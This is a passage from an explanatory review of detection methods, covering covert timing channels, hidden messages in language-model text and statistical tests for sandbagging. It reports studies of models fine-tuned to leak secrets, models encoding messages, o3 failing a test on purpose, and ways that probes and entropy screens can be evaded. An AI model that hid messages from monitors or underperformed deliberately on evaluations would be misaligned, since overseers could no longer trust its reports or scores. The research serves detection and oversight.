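| Entropy | 100% | 2% | 55% | 100% | 1% |
| Corrected conditional entropy | 100% | 100% | 95% | 4% | 0–1% |

The regularity test failed because ordinary traffic was so variable. Ordinary web traffic had an average score of 35.7, but the standard deviation was 36.6, and some samples scored close to zero. To keep false positives at 1%, Gianvecchio and Wang had to set the threshold at 0.41. The replay channel averaged 7.8, far below ordinary traffic, yet only 4% of its samples fell below the threshold. (The 54% for the on-off channel does not quite fit the published scores. With an average of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.056, at least 60% of the samples should have been below 0.41.)

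CCE worked better because ordinary traffic scored similarly from one sample to the next, with an average of 1.96 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The on-off and replay channels both averaged 2.22, close to the maximum of 2.32 for five categories. Their delays were too random because the message determined the order, which broke up the usual bursts. The model-based channel averaged 1.16 because its delays were too predictable. After a burst, it refitted its model to short delays and then generated too many of them in a row.

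JitterBug kept the order of real keystrokes and lengthened the average delay only from 1.264 to 1.274 seconds. Few delays moved between CCE's five broad categories, so CCE missed JitterBug. The entropy test, which uses much narrower categories, detected every sample.

Detection also takes time. Collecting 2,000 delays takes about 12 minutes at the average rate of ordinary web traffic and 42 minutes at JitterBug's rate. The on-off channel was detectable from 500 delays, but JitterBug was difficult to detect with fewer than 1,600. A sender can make detection harder by transmitting less, or by replaying longer stretches of real traffic, which preserves more of the original order but reduces capacity. If ordinary delays were independent of one another, there would be no order to disturb, and a replay channel with an encrypted message could be practically undetectable.

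### Retests on a university network

These detection rates do not carry over well to other networks. Faber's 2021 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Investigating the efficiency of detection methods against network covert timing channels*, tested 18 detection methods on eight channels, using web and remote-login traffic from a university building. Faber set the thresholds using only ordinary traffic, because a defender would not know which channel to expect. Faber also added jitter, the small random delays that occur in any network.

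The entropy test detected nearly all traffic from a channel with two fixed delays when there was no jitter, but none once the jitter had a standard deviation of one millisecond. Without jitter, all the delays fall into two of the 65,536 categories, which gives a very low entropy. A millisecond of jitter spreads them over enough categories to look ordinary. The sender gets this protection without doing anything. In Gianvecchio and Wang's experiment, the JitterBug traffic had crossed only four network links before they measured it, which may help explain their perfect detection rate.

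Some of the results were reversed in Faber's remote-login traffic, where CCE detected JitterBug and the entropy test did not. The on-off channel, which had been too random in the earlier experiment, now had CCE scores near zero. CCE depends on categories drawn from the surrounding traffic, so the same delays can look random on one network and repetitive on another. Faber's model-based channel also had unusually high scores instead of low ones, at least when it used the full range of delays. Unlike the earlier version, it did not refit its model during transmission.

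The regularity test did well against the channel with two fixed delays but failed against those that used real traffic or a model of it. Faber simulated the jitter and counted a method as successful at a given level of jitter if it detected at least half the covert traffic with no more than 20% false positives. Few methods met even this lenient standard consistently, and Faber concluded that existing methods were probably not reliable enough for realistic networks. Researchers still combine these measures. For example, in *Hiding the Trees in the Forest*, Fu et al. (2026) gave a machine-learning detector the regularity score, entropy and CCE as inputs.

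### Knowing how the message gets in

The successful tests relied on knowledge of how the sender embedded the message. The chi-square attack works because overwriting the lowest bit can turn 101 into 100 but never into 102. If a program instead adds or subtracts 1 at random whenever a lowest bit needs changing, 101 can become 100 or 102. Pixels then move between pairs, so the pair totals can change and an analyst can no longer derive the expected count of 120 from the suspect image. The test can therefore miss a message that is just as long and alters the picture just as much, because this embedding method doesn't produce the regularity the test checks for.

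Knowing exactly how a message was hidden can make even a tiny one detectable. Westfeld's paper on low embedding rates includes a test for MP3Stego, a program that hides messages in music files. The test examines the sizes of the blocks in the compressed file. It can detect a message that takes up only 0.001% of the file, but it would not work on a photograph.

Gianvecchio and Wang's results also depended partly on knowing which channel to expect. They looked for unusually high CCE scores from the replay channel and unusually low ones from the model-based channel. An analyst without that knowledge would have to look for both and accept the false alarms from each. Detectors that combine many statistics depend less on a single embedding method, but they usually have to learn from examples of traffic or images with hidden messages. For text written by a language model, an analyst may have no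 such examples and no idea how the model would encode a message.

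## Hidden messages in language-model text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score l, and the softmax formula converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / Σ exp(lⱼ)

For example, after "The soup was", the model might assign "hot" a probability of 50%, "cold" 25%, and "salty" and "good" 12.5% each. A program picks one of these words at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the process with the longer text.

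A sender can hide a message by replacing this random choice with a rule that picks each word from the plausible ones according to the message. A reader who knows the rule can then recover the message from the text. Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*, count 148 methods of hiding messages in text and 60 of detecting them.

Perplexity is a common measure of how natural such text looks. It shows how well a model predicts the text, token by token:

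perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(token | preceding text))

If a model assigns four tokens probabilities of 50%, 12.5%, 25% and 25%, the perplexity is 4, meaning the text is as hard to predict as a series of choices among four equally likely tokens. The minimum perplexity is 1, for text that the model predicts with certainty.

### When fluent text is easier to detect

Designers of hiding methods usually want low perplexity, meaning that the text is predictable to a language model. *A Content-Preserving Secure Linguistic Steganography* (2025), for instance, treats low perplexity as a sign that text is harder to distinguish from normal writing. That is reasonable if the monitor is a person, who would notice strange wording, but software can also detect text that is too predictable. Researchers therefore distinguish perceptual imperceptibility, where readers notice nothing odd, from statistical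 imperceptibility, where detection software finds nothing (*A Character-based Diffusion Embedding Algorithm for Enhancing the Generation Quality*, 2025).

Improving one can worsen the other. Yang and colleagues described this conflict in 2021, and *Zero-shot Generative Linguistic Steganography* (2024) reports it again in experiments with film reviews and tweets. As hiding methods packed more bits into each word, perplexity rose and the text became more chaotic, but its statistics moved closer to those of genuine text. The measure of closeness was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions P and Q with their average M:

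JSD = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where D(P‖M) = Σ P log₂(P/M)

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another common measure of how much two distributions differ.

The soup example shows how the conflict can arise. Suppose one crude method picks each of the two most likely words half the time, and another picks each of the four words a quarter of the time.

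| How the word is chosen | Hidden bits per word | Perplexity | Divergence from honest sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest sampling | 0 | 3.36 | 0 |
| Two likeliest words, equally often | 1 | 2.83 | 0.16 |
| All four words, equally often | 2 | 4.76 | 0.06 |

The two-word method has the lowest perplexity, but it is the easiest to detect because "salty" and "good" never appear. In 100 such sentences, honest sampling would produce one of these words about 25 times, and the probability that neither would appear is about 3 in 10 trillion. The four-word method uses unlikely words too often, so its text reads worse, but an analyst would need about twice as much text to detect it with the same confidence.

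The two-word text is more regular than honestly sampled text. People also do not always choose the most predictable word, so perplexity lower than that of human writing can be a warning sign. This sign is weak by itself, because ordinary model text also tends to lack variety.

The experimental evidence is less clear-cut than the example. According to *Zero-shot Generative Linguistic Steganography*, some methods with better perplexity and divergence scores still produced worse text and were easier to detect, so neither score reliably predicts detection. Dai and Cai had already shown in *Towards Near-imperceptible Steganographic Text* (2019) that several systems relied on unstated assumptions about the statistics of fluent text. *On Information Hiding in Natural Language Systems* (2022), a review that also describes the conflict, found that researchers had no common standard for measuring what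 readers notice, so human detection is difficult to judge too.

### Rare tokens that go missing

Newer hiding methods try to use every token exactly as often as honest sampling would. In practice, a computer stores probabilities with limited precision, and a method may have no way to produce a token whose probability is too small for its arithmetic. Cao, Wang and Hu named this flaw "low-probability vanishing" in *Breaking the "Provable Security"* (2026) and built a test for it. An analyst who has the sender's model calculates the probability of each token in a text, counts the tokens below some very low threshold, and compares the count with the number that honest sampling predicts:

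z = (expected − observed) / √expected

A large positive z means that rare tokens are missing. This is a different kind of over-regularity from low perplexity, because the common words can all occur at the right rate.

*STEALTH* (2026) reran the test on text from three families of open models, with about 880,000 tokens each of honest text and of text from a new hiding method. About 74 tokens in that much honest text should have had a probability below 1 in 17 million. A source that could never produce such tokens would therefore score 8.6.

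| Source of the text | Below 1 in 65,536 | Below 1 in 17 million | Below 1 in 4.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, standard sampling software | 3.7 | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| Honest, more precise sampler | −1.1 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| Older hiding method, 32-bit precision | −1.9 | −2.1 | 0.4 |
| Older hiding method, 16-bit precision | −1.0 | −1.7 | −18.5 |
| Older hiding method, 12-bit precision | −8.3 | −56.4 | −385.2 |
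| New hiding method | 0.3 | 1.6 | −0.2 |

Text with no hidden message had too few rare tokens, about 19 instead of 74 for a score of 6.4, because a widely used sampling program adds up probabilities with too little precision. The imprecise hiding methods produced far too many rare tokens, probably because of rounding. At 12-bit precision, the smallest probability above zero is 1 in 4,096, which is a huge increase for a token that should appear once in several billion.

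An analyst who took every shortage as a sign of hiding would thus have flagged the standard software and cleared the older method. The test detects imprecise arithmetic, so the analyst must know which sampling program an honest sender would have used to interpret the result. The test also needs a lot of text. On one model, the tokens that the 32-bit method could not produce had a combined probability of 1.7 in a million, so a million tokens of that method's output would lack only about two.

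Detectors that learn from examples did not do much better. *STEALTH* tested them on the 12-bit method, whose faults are large by the field's standards. It reported AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random text with a hidden message above a random one without, so guessing scores 0.5. The best detector that used only the text scored between 0.52 and 0.59. One that also used the sender's model to calculate each token's probability and rank reached 0.67 at most. Each comparison used only 200 texts of each kind, and more examples might have helped. Yan and colleagues call detection with large language models underexplored and list only five methods that could be adapted to them.

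### Honest text from a suspect model

All the tests in the table assume that the hider interferes with sampling from a model that does not itself hide messages. They fail if the model learned to hide messages during training, because its probabilities then already include this behaviour and text sampled from it fits them perfectly.

The analyst therefore needs honest text from somewhere else. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* calls this search circular, because collecting honest examples requires already knowing which examples contain hidden messages. A common workaround is to ask another language model whether the text looks suspicious or unintelligible. This check misses messages in normal-looking text and raises false alarms over odd wording that is only a by-product of training.

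An earlier version of the same model is a poor reference because developers routinely fine-tune models, which means training them further on a narrower set of examples. A bank might fine-tune a model on its letters to customers so that it writes more formally. Fine-tuning of this kind is meant to change which words the model chooses, so a difference from the earlier version is expected and doesn't prove that the text hides a message.

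Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, studied a scenario in which an organisation runs a model on its own computers to keep its data private, unaware that someone has fine-tuned the model to leak secrets through its public replies. The team fine-tuned open models to conceal a four-letter secret in this way. Perplexity and KL divergence rose, but in most cases stayed within the range that heavy fine-tuning normally produces, and the text remained coherent. One model, Ministral-8B, wrote noticeably worse text when the team retrained all its weights instead of making a smaller adjustment.

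Westphal and colleagues also argue that much longer messages would cause little divergence. In their example, the most likely next token has a probability of 50%, another has 30%, and the rest share 20%. If the message requires the 30% token, the model can raise it to a tie for first place by changing the probabilities to about 39.7%, 39.7% and 20.5%. The KL divergence is then only 0.026, using natural logarithms. But they apply this figure to a message of ten bits per token, which would often require a token much less likely than the runner-up. By the same formula, raising a token from 0.1% to a tie for first place takes a divergence of about 1.0, or forty times as much. The experiments support the claim for one bit per token, but the argument for extending it to ten is weak.

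### Probes inside the model

Since the text was a poor guide, Westphal and colleagues examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They trained linear probes, simple formulas for predicting one fact from the activations, and tested whether the probes could recover the secrets. They used 1,000 texts, each with a different 32-bit secret, and a separate probe for each bit position.

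At the last layer, the probes predicted 95–100% of the bits correctly in most of the leaking models and about 60% in unmodified models. Guessing would give 50%. The difference between leaking and unmodified models was small in the earlier layers. A plausible reason it was larger at the last layer is that a leaking model has to combine the secret with its choice of word just before it produces the word, while an unmodified model doesn't need the secret at that point.

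These probes require knowledge of the code that links tokens to bits. A second kind requires only the suspicion that a particular secret is leaking, and tries to reconstruct the model's internal representation of that secret. It also separated leaking models from unmodified ones, though less sharply. When the team scrambled the messages so that nobody could decode them from the text, it still worked, except on the fully retrained Ministral-8B.

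The method requires access to the model's activations, which outside users of a commercial model usually lack, and an unmodified copy of the model for comparison. No such copy exists if the hiding arose during the model's original training. Probes can also be evaded. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) trained models whose hidden messages the probes missed, then restored detection with a specially designed set of test texts.

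### Comparing what two readers learn

A different approach is to ignore how the text looks and measure whom it helps. A hidden message should be more useful to a reader who can decode it than to one who cannot. The definition in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography* compares a receiver, which may know the code, with a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that does not. Both answer the same questions with and without the suspect text. The improvement in a reader's score is the usable information, I, that the text gives that reader, and the normalised steganographic gap is

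gap = 1 − I(sentinel) / I(receiver)

If the text raises both the receiver's and the sentinel's scores by 40 percentage points, the gap is 0. If it raises the receiver's score by 40 points and the sentinel's by 10, the gap is 0.75, meaning three quarters of the useful content is available only to the receiver.

In one experiment, models tracked whether a coin showed heads or tails through a series of flips, writing out their reasoning. The researchers trained one model to replace "heads" and "tails" with four codewords, another to use only two of those codewords, and a third to use none. The four-codeword model's reasoning raised its own accuracy by 52 points, the two-codeword model's by 37, and that of the model without codewords by only about 4. The gap, meaning the share of the writer's gain that the reader missed, was 0.29 for the two-codeword model and 0.92 for the model without codewords.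 When the same model wrote and read the reasoning, the gap was practically 0.

The gap also stayed at or below 0 when information was indirect but not secret. A model learned to summarise loan applications in a negative tone for applicants of one nationality and a positive tone for those of another, without stating the nationality. It then predicted the biased loan decisions from its summaries with 88% accuracy, but so did an untrained sentinel. Any capable reader could pick up the tone, so the summaries did not count as steganography, even though they hid the real reason for a decision from a casual reader.

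The approach doesn't need honest text, but it does need a suitable sentinel, which may be just as hard to find. A sentinel that shares the suspect's code will benefit from the text as much as the suspect does, so the gap will be 0. In a cipher experiment with a suspect based on GPT-4.1, the gaps were smaller for sentinels also based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on the newer GPT-5, possibly because related models can partly read one another's codes. A much weaker sentinel is also unsuitable, because it may fail to follow difficult but honest reasoning, which would look like a hidden message, or it may benefit more than the suspect from any help, which would hide a real one.

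The questions also have to concern the hidden content. When the researchers enciphered the words in a model's reasoning but left the numbers alone, the gap was near 0 for solving the problem because the numbers were enough, so an investigator who asked only about the answers would have found nothing. The gap was large for a question about whether the reasoning mentioned being in a test.

### Whether models hide messages unprompted

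Published research has not confirmed any case of a frontier model, one of the most capable available, covertly encoding messages without prompting or training designed to make it do so. In April 2026, the developers of the steganographic gap simulated hidden reasoning because they judged existing models too weak at it. The closest thing to a natural example is some strangely worded reasoning by OpenAI's o3, which could be an attempt at a code or a harmless quirk of training. However, in 2024 Mathew and colleagues produced hidden communication by training models against an overseer, without teaching them any particular code.

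Models asked to hide a message can also choose their own way of hiding it. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three smaller commercial models hide short messages in 7,200 replies to ordinary requests. In 706 of the replies, they could reconstruct the message from a pattern that the instructions had not specified. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 675 of these, or 28% of its replies. They found some of the patterns only after examining the texts, so some matches could be coincidental, but the same procedures produced no matches in 1,500 texts paired with unrelated messages.

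A monitor who checked only for the specified pattern would have missed those messages. Having another model try to read the text is also unreliable. In 168 replies, the model meant to decode the message failed even though the message was there. The instructions requested a hidden message every time, so the experiment is evidence that models can hide messages, but it doesn't measure how often they would do so unasked.

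As of April 2026, Anthropic was the only leading developer to have published tests for encoded reasoning. Its researchers have one model paraphrase another's reasoning, then train copies of the original base model on either the paraphrases or the original wording. If the copy trained on the original wording performs better, that wording may have carried hidden information. But that copy could also perform better because the paraphrases left out a legitimate reasoning step. The test also misses any code that survives paraphrasing or that the copies fail to learn.

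## Answer positions when models are told to underperform

On a multiple-choice test, a model can only choose a letter, which leaves far less room for concealment than free text. One way to look for sandbagging in those choices comes from research on people who fake an impairment.

### Scoring below chance

Symptom validity testing checks whether someone who claims an impairment is answering in good faith. The examiner offers a fixed set of answers to each question and does not accept "I don't know". People who can't do the task have to guess, so a score well below chance on a two-option test suggests that the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them.

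*Effectiveness of the forced-choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect in Japan who answered "I do not know" even to single-digit sums. Tsuji showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. The suspect chose two 10-yen coins and a 50-yen coin over a 100-yen coin, and went on to choose the wrong set more than ten times in a row. Someone guessing would get ten in a row wrong about once in 1,000 attempts.

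The binomial formula gives the probability of exactly k correct guesses in n questions:

P(k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here p is the chance of guessing one question correctly, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n questions are answered correctly. The test adds the probabilities of the observed score and every lower one. Another of Tsuji's suspects mixed in some right answers and got 5 out of 22. Guessing produces a score of 5 or less only 0.8% of the time.

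Having more options weakens the test. Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum (2020), in *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, worked out the limits of guessing for hearing tests with two to ten options, and found that a lower limit exists only if there are enough questions. With ten options, a guesser gets all of 20 questions wrong 12% of the time, and it takes 29 wrong answers in a row to bring the probability below 5%. (Steffens and colleagues compare the probability of the exact score with 5%, without adding the lower scores. By that rule, 45 correct answers to 100 two-option questions would be suspicious, although guessers score 45 or less about 18% of the time.)

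A below-chance score is also weaker evidence that a test-taker knows the right answers when each question has many options. Someone who can spot one wrong option in each question, and always picks it, will score zero without knowing any right answers. Steffens and colleagues note that faulty equipment can also produce low scores. An answer key whose letters don't match the options could do the same.

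Forensic specialists regard a below-chance score as the best evidence of faking, according to *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025), but many fakers don't score that low. In laboratory studies, the tests detect 40% to 60% of fakers, and about 95% of honest test-takers pass, according to *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019). Roughly 40% of fakers deliberately choose wrong answers. Another 45% to 50% guess how the test works and mix right and wrong answers to score near chance.

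Fakers who mix right and wrong answers can also be too regular, because they switch between the two too often. People who try to produce a random sequence of two options switch about 60% of the time, whereas chance gives 50%. Orthey and colleagues asked volunteers to feign red-green colour blindness over 100 questions and analysed the 73 who tried to look random. On the standard version of the test, the total score could not distinguish them from simulated guessers (an AUC of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance). Counting the switches between right and wrong answers did somewhat better, at 0.69. In a second version, where the colours varied in strength, the count did not work reliably. The test also has to be long, because a 60% switching rate is two standard deviations above chance over 100 questions but less than one over 20.

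Clinicians therefore rarely wait for a score below chance. The Test of Memory Malingering shows people 50 drawings and then asks them to pick each one out of a pair. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* gives 45 or less as the score that should make an examiner suspect faking, although only a score of 18 or less would be significantly below chance. The high cut-off works because the task looks harder than it is, and fakers wrongly assume that impaired people would fail it. Using several tests also helps. *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests* (Greve, Binder and Bianchini, 2009) examined 1,032 people with claimed brain injuries, toxic exposure or chronic pain, and found more below-chance results when examiners gave several tests, and on sections that looked more difficult.

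### Three small models told to do badly

Jon-Paul Cacioli, an independent researcher in Melbourne, tried the below-chance test on language models in *Below-Chance Blindness*, the first of three experiments in 2026. He preregistered all three, publishing his predictions and planned analysis before collecting any data.

The first experiment used three small open models: Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. Each answered 500 questions in each of four subjects (physics, law, psychology and economics) under four kinds of instruction, which gave 24,000 answers in all. Every question had ten options, A to J, and the models had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning. In the sandbagging condition, the models were told to "deliberately underperform" and answer like a much weaker model.

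Guessing would give a score of 10%. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Cacioli's test counted a score as below chance only if it was about 6% or less. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored that low, and the lowest score was 15.6%, from Llama in law. Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction to underperform, giving the same answer as before to between 61% and 89% of the questions in each subject. Llama followed it, and its score in economics, for example, fell from 49.2% to 30.0%.

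Llama lowered its scores by favouring certain letters. The normalised entropy of its answers dropped from 0.977 to 0.793, as E and F came to account for more than half of them. Cacioli calls this positional collapse, a concentration of answers on a few option letters largely regardless of content. For comparison, suppose a model puts half its answers on one of ten letters and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, so that each of those gets 5.6%. Its normalised entropy is

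[−0.5 ln 0.5 − 9 × 0.0556 ln 0.0556] / ln 10 = (0.347 + 1.445) / 2.303 = 0.78

Chance cannot explain a drop of this size. In 2,000 answers drawn evenly from ten letters, random variation lowers the average entropy by only about 0.001.

The collapse sometimes raised Llama's score. The instruction to underperform raised it by 33 percentage points on physics questions whose correct answer was E and lowered it by 23 points on those whose correct answer was A.

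Two of the models did score below chance when given a more specific instruction, to pick the option least likely to be correct. Qwen scored 2.4% in economics, getting about 4 of 167 questions right, where guessing would get about 17. Guessing would produce a score that low about once in 7,000 tests. Phi scored 3% in psychology and economics. Neither was clearly below chance in law, and Llama did not fall below chance in any subject. Qwen and Phi could therefore avoid correct answers, but an instruction to underperform did not make them do so. This does not show that they knew all the answers they avoided, since they only had to recognise a bad option.

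### Rotating the options

The first experiment kept the options in their original order, so Llama might have picked E and F because of the content the test's designers tended to put there. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli gave the same models the same 2,000 questions, both in the original order and with each question's options moved along by one to nine places. An option listed under B might move to G, while the letters stayed where they were.

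Llama's preference stayed with the letters. Under the sandbagging instruction it chose E for 51.2% of the questions in the original order and for 49.9% after rotation. Moving just 2.5% of the answers to other letters would make the two distributions identical. By the same measure, 48.1% of the answers would have to move to turn Llama's honest distribution into its sandbagging one. (Cacioli also gives Jensen–Shannon divergences of 0.027 and 0.386 for these comparisons, but these appear to be square roots. By the formula used for hidden messages in text, the values would be about 0.001 and 0.2.)

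Entropy fell from 0.972 to 0.681, further than in the first experiment. The final value is also below the 0.78 of the worked example, because many of the remaining answers went to F and G. It is unclear why the two experiments differ. Cacioli ran the model at temperature 0, where it always gives its most probable answer, so the same prompt should have produced the same letters. A change in wording or software could explain the difference. The second experiment also did not reproduce a smaller finding from the first, that Phi favoured J when told to underperform.

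When told to underperform on questions with rotated options, Llama got 72.1% right when the answer was E and only 4.3% right when it was A. When it answered honestly, it got 38.0% right when the answer was E. If Llama had ignored the content of the questions, it would have chosen E about half the time whether or not E was correct, so the 72.1% shows that content still mattered. Llama also favoured correct answers at F and G, which helps explain why its score never fell below chance.

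The main preregistered test was inconclusive. Cacioli had predicted that a model following letters would give the same letter before and after rotation on more than 50% of questions. Llama did so on 37.3%. On 19.7% it chose the same option under its new letter, and on 43.0% it did neither.

That threshold was too strict, as Cacioli acknowledges. Two independent sets of random answers with Llama's letter frequencies would agree on about 31% of the questions, so 37.3% is close to what a general preference for E, F and G would produce. But such random answers would match the same option after it moved to a new letter only about 8% of the time, compared with the observed 19.7%. Llama is best described as having a strong preference for certain letters and a weaker one for certain answers.

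Rotation cannot show whether Llama preferred the letter E or the fifth place in the list, because E is always fifth. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) separates the effects of letter and place for a different model, which favoured the first of four options on a cybersecurity test. When the letters appeared in scrambled order, the model chose the option in first place 30.5% of the time and the option labelled A 31.2% of the time, so both place and letter affected its answers.

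### Six ways of asking for bad answers

*Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (Cacioli, 2026) compared six instructions on the same 2,000 questions, using Llama-3-8B and the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B. The last column below gives the correlation between how difficult a question was for the model under honest instructions and whether the model answered it correctly under the new ones. A negative value means the model still did better on the easier questions.

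| Instruction to Llama-3-8B | Normalised entropy | Most common letter | Accuracy | Correlation with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 0.97 | B, 14% | 38.4% | – |
| Vague adversarial instruction | 0.92 | G, 23% | 29.9% | −0.57 |
| Underperform | 0.70 | E, 50% | 21.7% | −0.37 |
| Imitate lower ability | 0.53 | E, 53% | 14.2% | −0.18 |
| Give wrong answers | 0.86 | G, 33% | 13.5% | −0.12 |
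| Find the right answer, then avoid it | 0.006 | I, 99.9% | 9.9% | +0.07 |
| Pick the least likely answer | 0.80 | I, 36% | 16.9% | −0.17 |

The model's answers still depended on the questions despite the collapse. Under the plain instruction to underperform, half the answers were E, but the correlation with difficulty was −0.37. That works out to about 41% correct on the questions the model had answered correctly when honest, and 10% on the rest. An evaluator who discarded these answers would lose information about which questions the model can answer.

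The two-step instruction, to find the right answer and then avoid it, produced the most extreme collapse. Llama-3-8B chose option I on 99.9% of the questions and Llama-3.1-8B on 87.4%. Both also chose I every time Cacioli asked for a letter without giving a question. The instruction seems to have been too complicated for models of this size, so they defaulted to one letter. Cacioli tested only one two-step instruction, so the number of steps may not have caused the collapse.

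A model that successfully avoided the right answers would do worst on the questions it found easiest, giving a clearly positive correlation between difficulty and accuracy. Orthey and colleagues cite an experiment in which human fakers showed this pattern, scoring below chance on easy items and closer to chance on hard ones. Neither Llama model showed it under any of the six instructions, and no score was clearly below chance.

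Entropy also missed some underperformance. Cacioli's screen flagged a set of answers if entropy was below 0.90 and one letter made up more than 40% of them. It flagged Llama-3-8B's answers when the model was told to underperform, to imitate lower ability, or to find and avoid the right answer. It didn't flag them when the model was told to give wrong answers, even though accuracy fell by almost two-thirds.

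### Honest models with favourite letters

A short test is enough to detect positional collapse where it occurs. If an evaluator rotates the options so that each of ten letters is correct equally often, a model that knows the answers should use all the letters about equally. Even random answers would put ten or more out of 20 on the same letter in only about one in 14,000 tests. The evaluator needs only the letters the model chose, not its weights, activations or written reasoning.

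But a model can choose one letter far more often than the others without sandbagging. *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024) found that 13 of 26 small models answered "A" almost every time, though they had not been told to do badly. The entropy of their answers would have been far lower than that of Llama's. They probably could not handle the format, but an evaluator who saw only the letters could not tell this from deliberate failure.

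More capable models can have a milder preference for certain answer positions, and it can depend on their confidence. On the cybersecurity questions in *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, the model chose the first option 42.5% of the time when its confidence was below 50%, although that option was correct only 21.8% of the time. The preference disappeared when its confidence was at least 90%. If the other three options shared the remaining answers equally, the entropy on the uncertain questions would fall only to about 0.95, a much smaller drop than Cacioli found.

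Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, built this dependence into a statistical model of how 189 language models answered 31,554 questions. Each language model has a general preference for certain positions and a separate fallback pattern, which gains weight as a question becomes too hard for it:

fallback weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−[w₀ − κ(θ − b)]))

Here θ is the language model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and w₀ and κ are constants estimated from the data. When Fei and colleagues left either the position preferences or the fallback patterns out of their statistical model, the share of answers they predicted correctly fell by less than 0.2 percentage points. This suggests that such habits have little effect on most language models most of the time, though the rest of the statistical model may have absorbed some of their effect.

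An evaluator should therefore compare the letters a model picks with those it picks on other questions of similar difficulty. A model that spreads its answers evenly across the letters on hard history questions but picks E on half of the questions about biological weapons would deserve a closer look. Cacioli's comparison was easier because he could tell the same model to answer the same questions honestly. A model that was secretly sandbagging might not obey that instruction.

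The rate of false alarms under other prompts is unknown. Cacioli tested two innocent but odd prompts on each of the two Llama models. One told the model to pick any option, and the other paired real options with a nonsense question. None of the four results triggered the screen, but zero out of four is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 53%. One result had an entropy of 0.907, just above the threshold. Cacioli notes that hostile or high-pressure prompts might cause a collapse without sandbagging.

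### Larger models

All the evidence for positional collapse under sandbagging instructions comes from one researcher, Cacioli, who used one set of questions and essentially one family of models. Every model was small and was explicitly told to fail. Cacioli did not test models with a hidden password or a motive of their own to do badly. Nobody appears to have published a replication by another team or on a frontier model.

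Simply asking a more capable model to do badly may not work. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) had language models take a reading test in the role of a 10- or 11-year-old Norwegian pupil who might make mistakes. Real pupils averaged 68.7%, but the most capable models, such as GPT-5.4, approached 98%. In *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026), three models answering algebra questions stayed within 14 percentage points of the maximum score whatever level of student the prompt described. Both papers asked models to play a role rather than ordering them to fail, and OpenAI's o3 did fail its chemistry test on purpose when it had a reason to.

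A model that can fail on purpose may not need to favour one letter. It could work out the correct answer and then choose a plausible wrong one. If the options are rotated, those wrong answers would be spread over all the letters. For this reason, Cacioli expects the entropy test to become less useful as models improve. He adds that developers have begun to train models to ignore the order of options, which could remove the signal altogether.

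More capable models might be easier to test in one respect, because their honest answers would provide a cleaner comparison. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Tamba gave four commercial models the answer options in every possible order. Position bias was detectable only when a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models were right too often for any preference to show. If a capable model ever did suddenly concentrate its answers on one letter, the change would therefore be easier to notice.

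Some newer sandbagging tests use open-ended questions, so there are no answer letters to analyze. In *Propensities Please*, models answer 20 such questions about data analysis after learning that a high score will lead to training that removes much of their ability. Another model reads the full transcript, including the reasoning, and a question counts as sandbagged only if the answer is wrong and the transcript shows that the error was deliberate. This method can detect careful sandbagging that an entropy test would miss, provided the model's reasoning reveals its intention.

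On multiple-choice tests, a model could also evade both of Cacioli's measures by answering 40% of the questions correctly and choosing plausible wrong answers for the rest. Its score would be well above chance, and its answers would be spread evenly across the letters. To detect this, an evaluator would have to examine which questions the model got wrong, as person-fit statistics do.

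## Answer patterns, difficulty and controlled scores

Person-fit statistics belong to item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. To fake a low score convincingly, a model has to miss the questions that a weak test-taker would plausibly miss. Someone who really is weak at chemistry, for example, fails hard chemistry questions more often than easy ones.

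In the two-parameter version of the theory, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

As before, θ is ability and b is difficulty, while a is the question's discrimination. Ability and difficulty share a scale, and a test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Discrimination determines how sharply that chance rises with ability. A test-taker whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance if the discrimination is 1 and a 95% chance if it is 3. The older Rasch model gives every question the same discrimination.

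### The same score from opposite answers

Suppose a test has five questions with difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, all with a discrimination of 1. One test-taker gets the three easiest right (11100) and another gets the three hardest right (00111). Both score three out of five, so both have an estimated ability of 0.59. At that ability, the chances of answering each question correctly, from easiest to hardest, are 93%, 83%, 64%, 40% and 20%.

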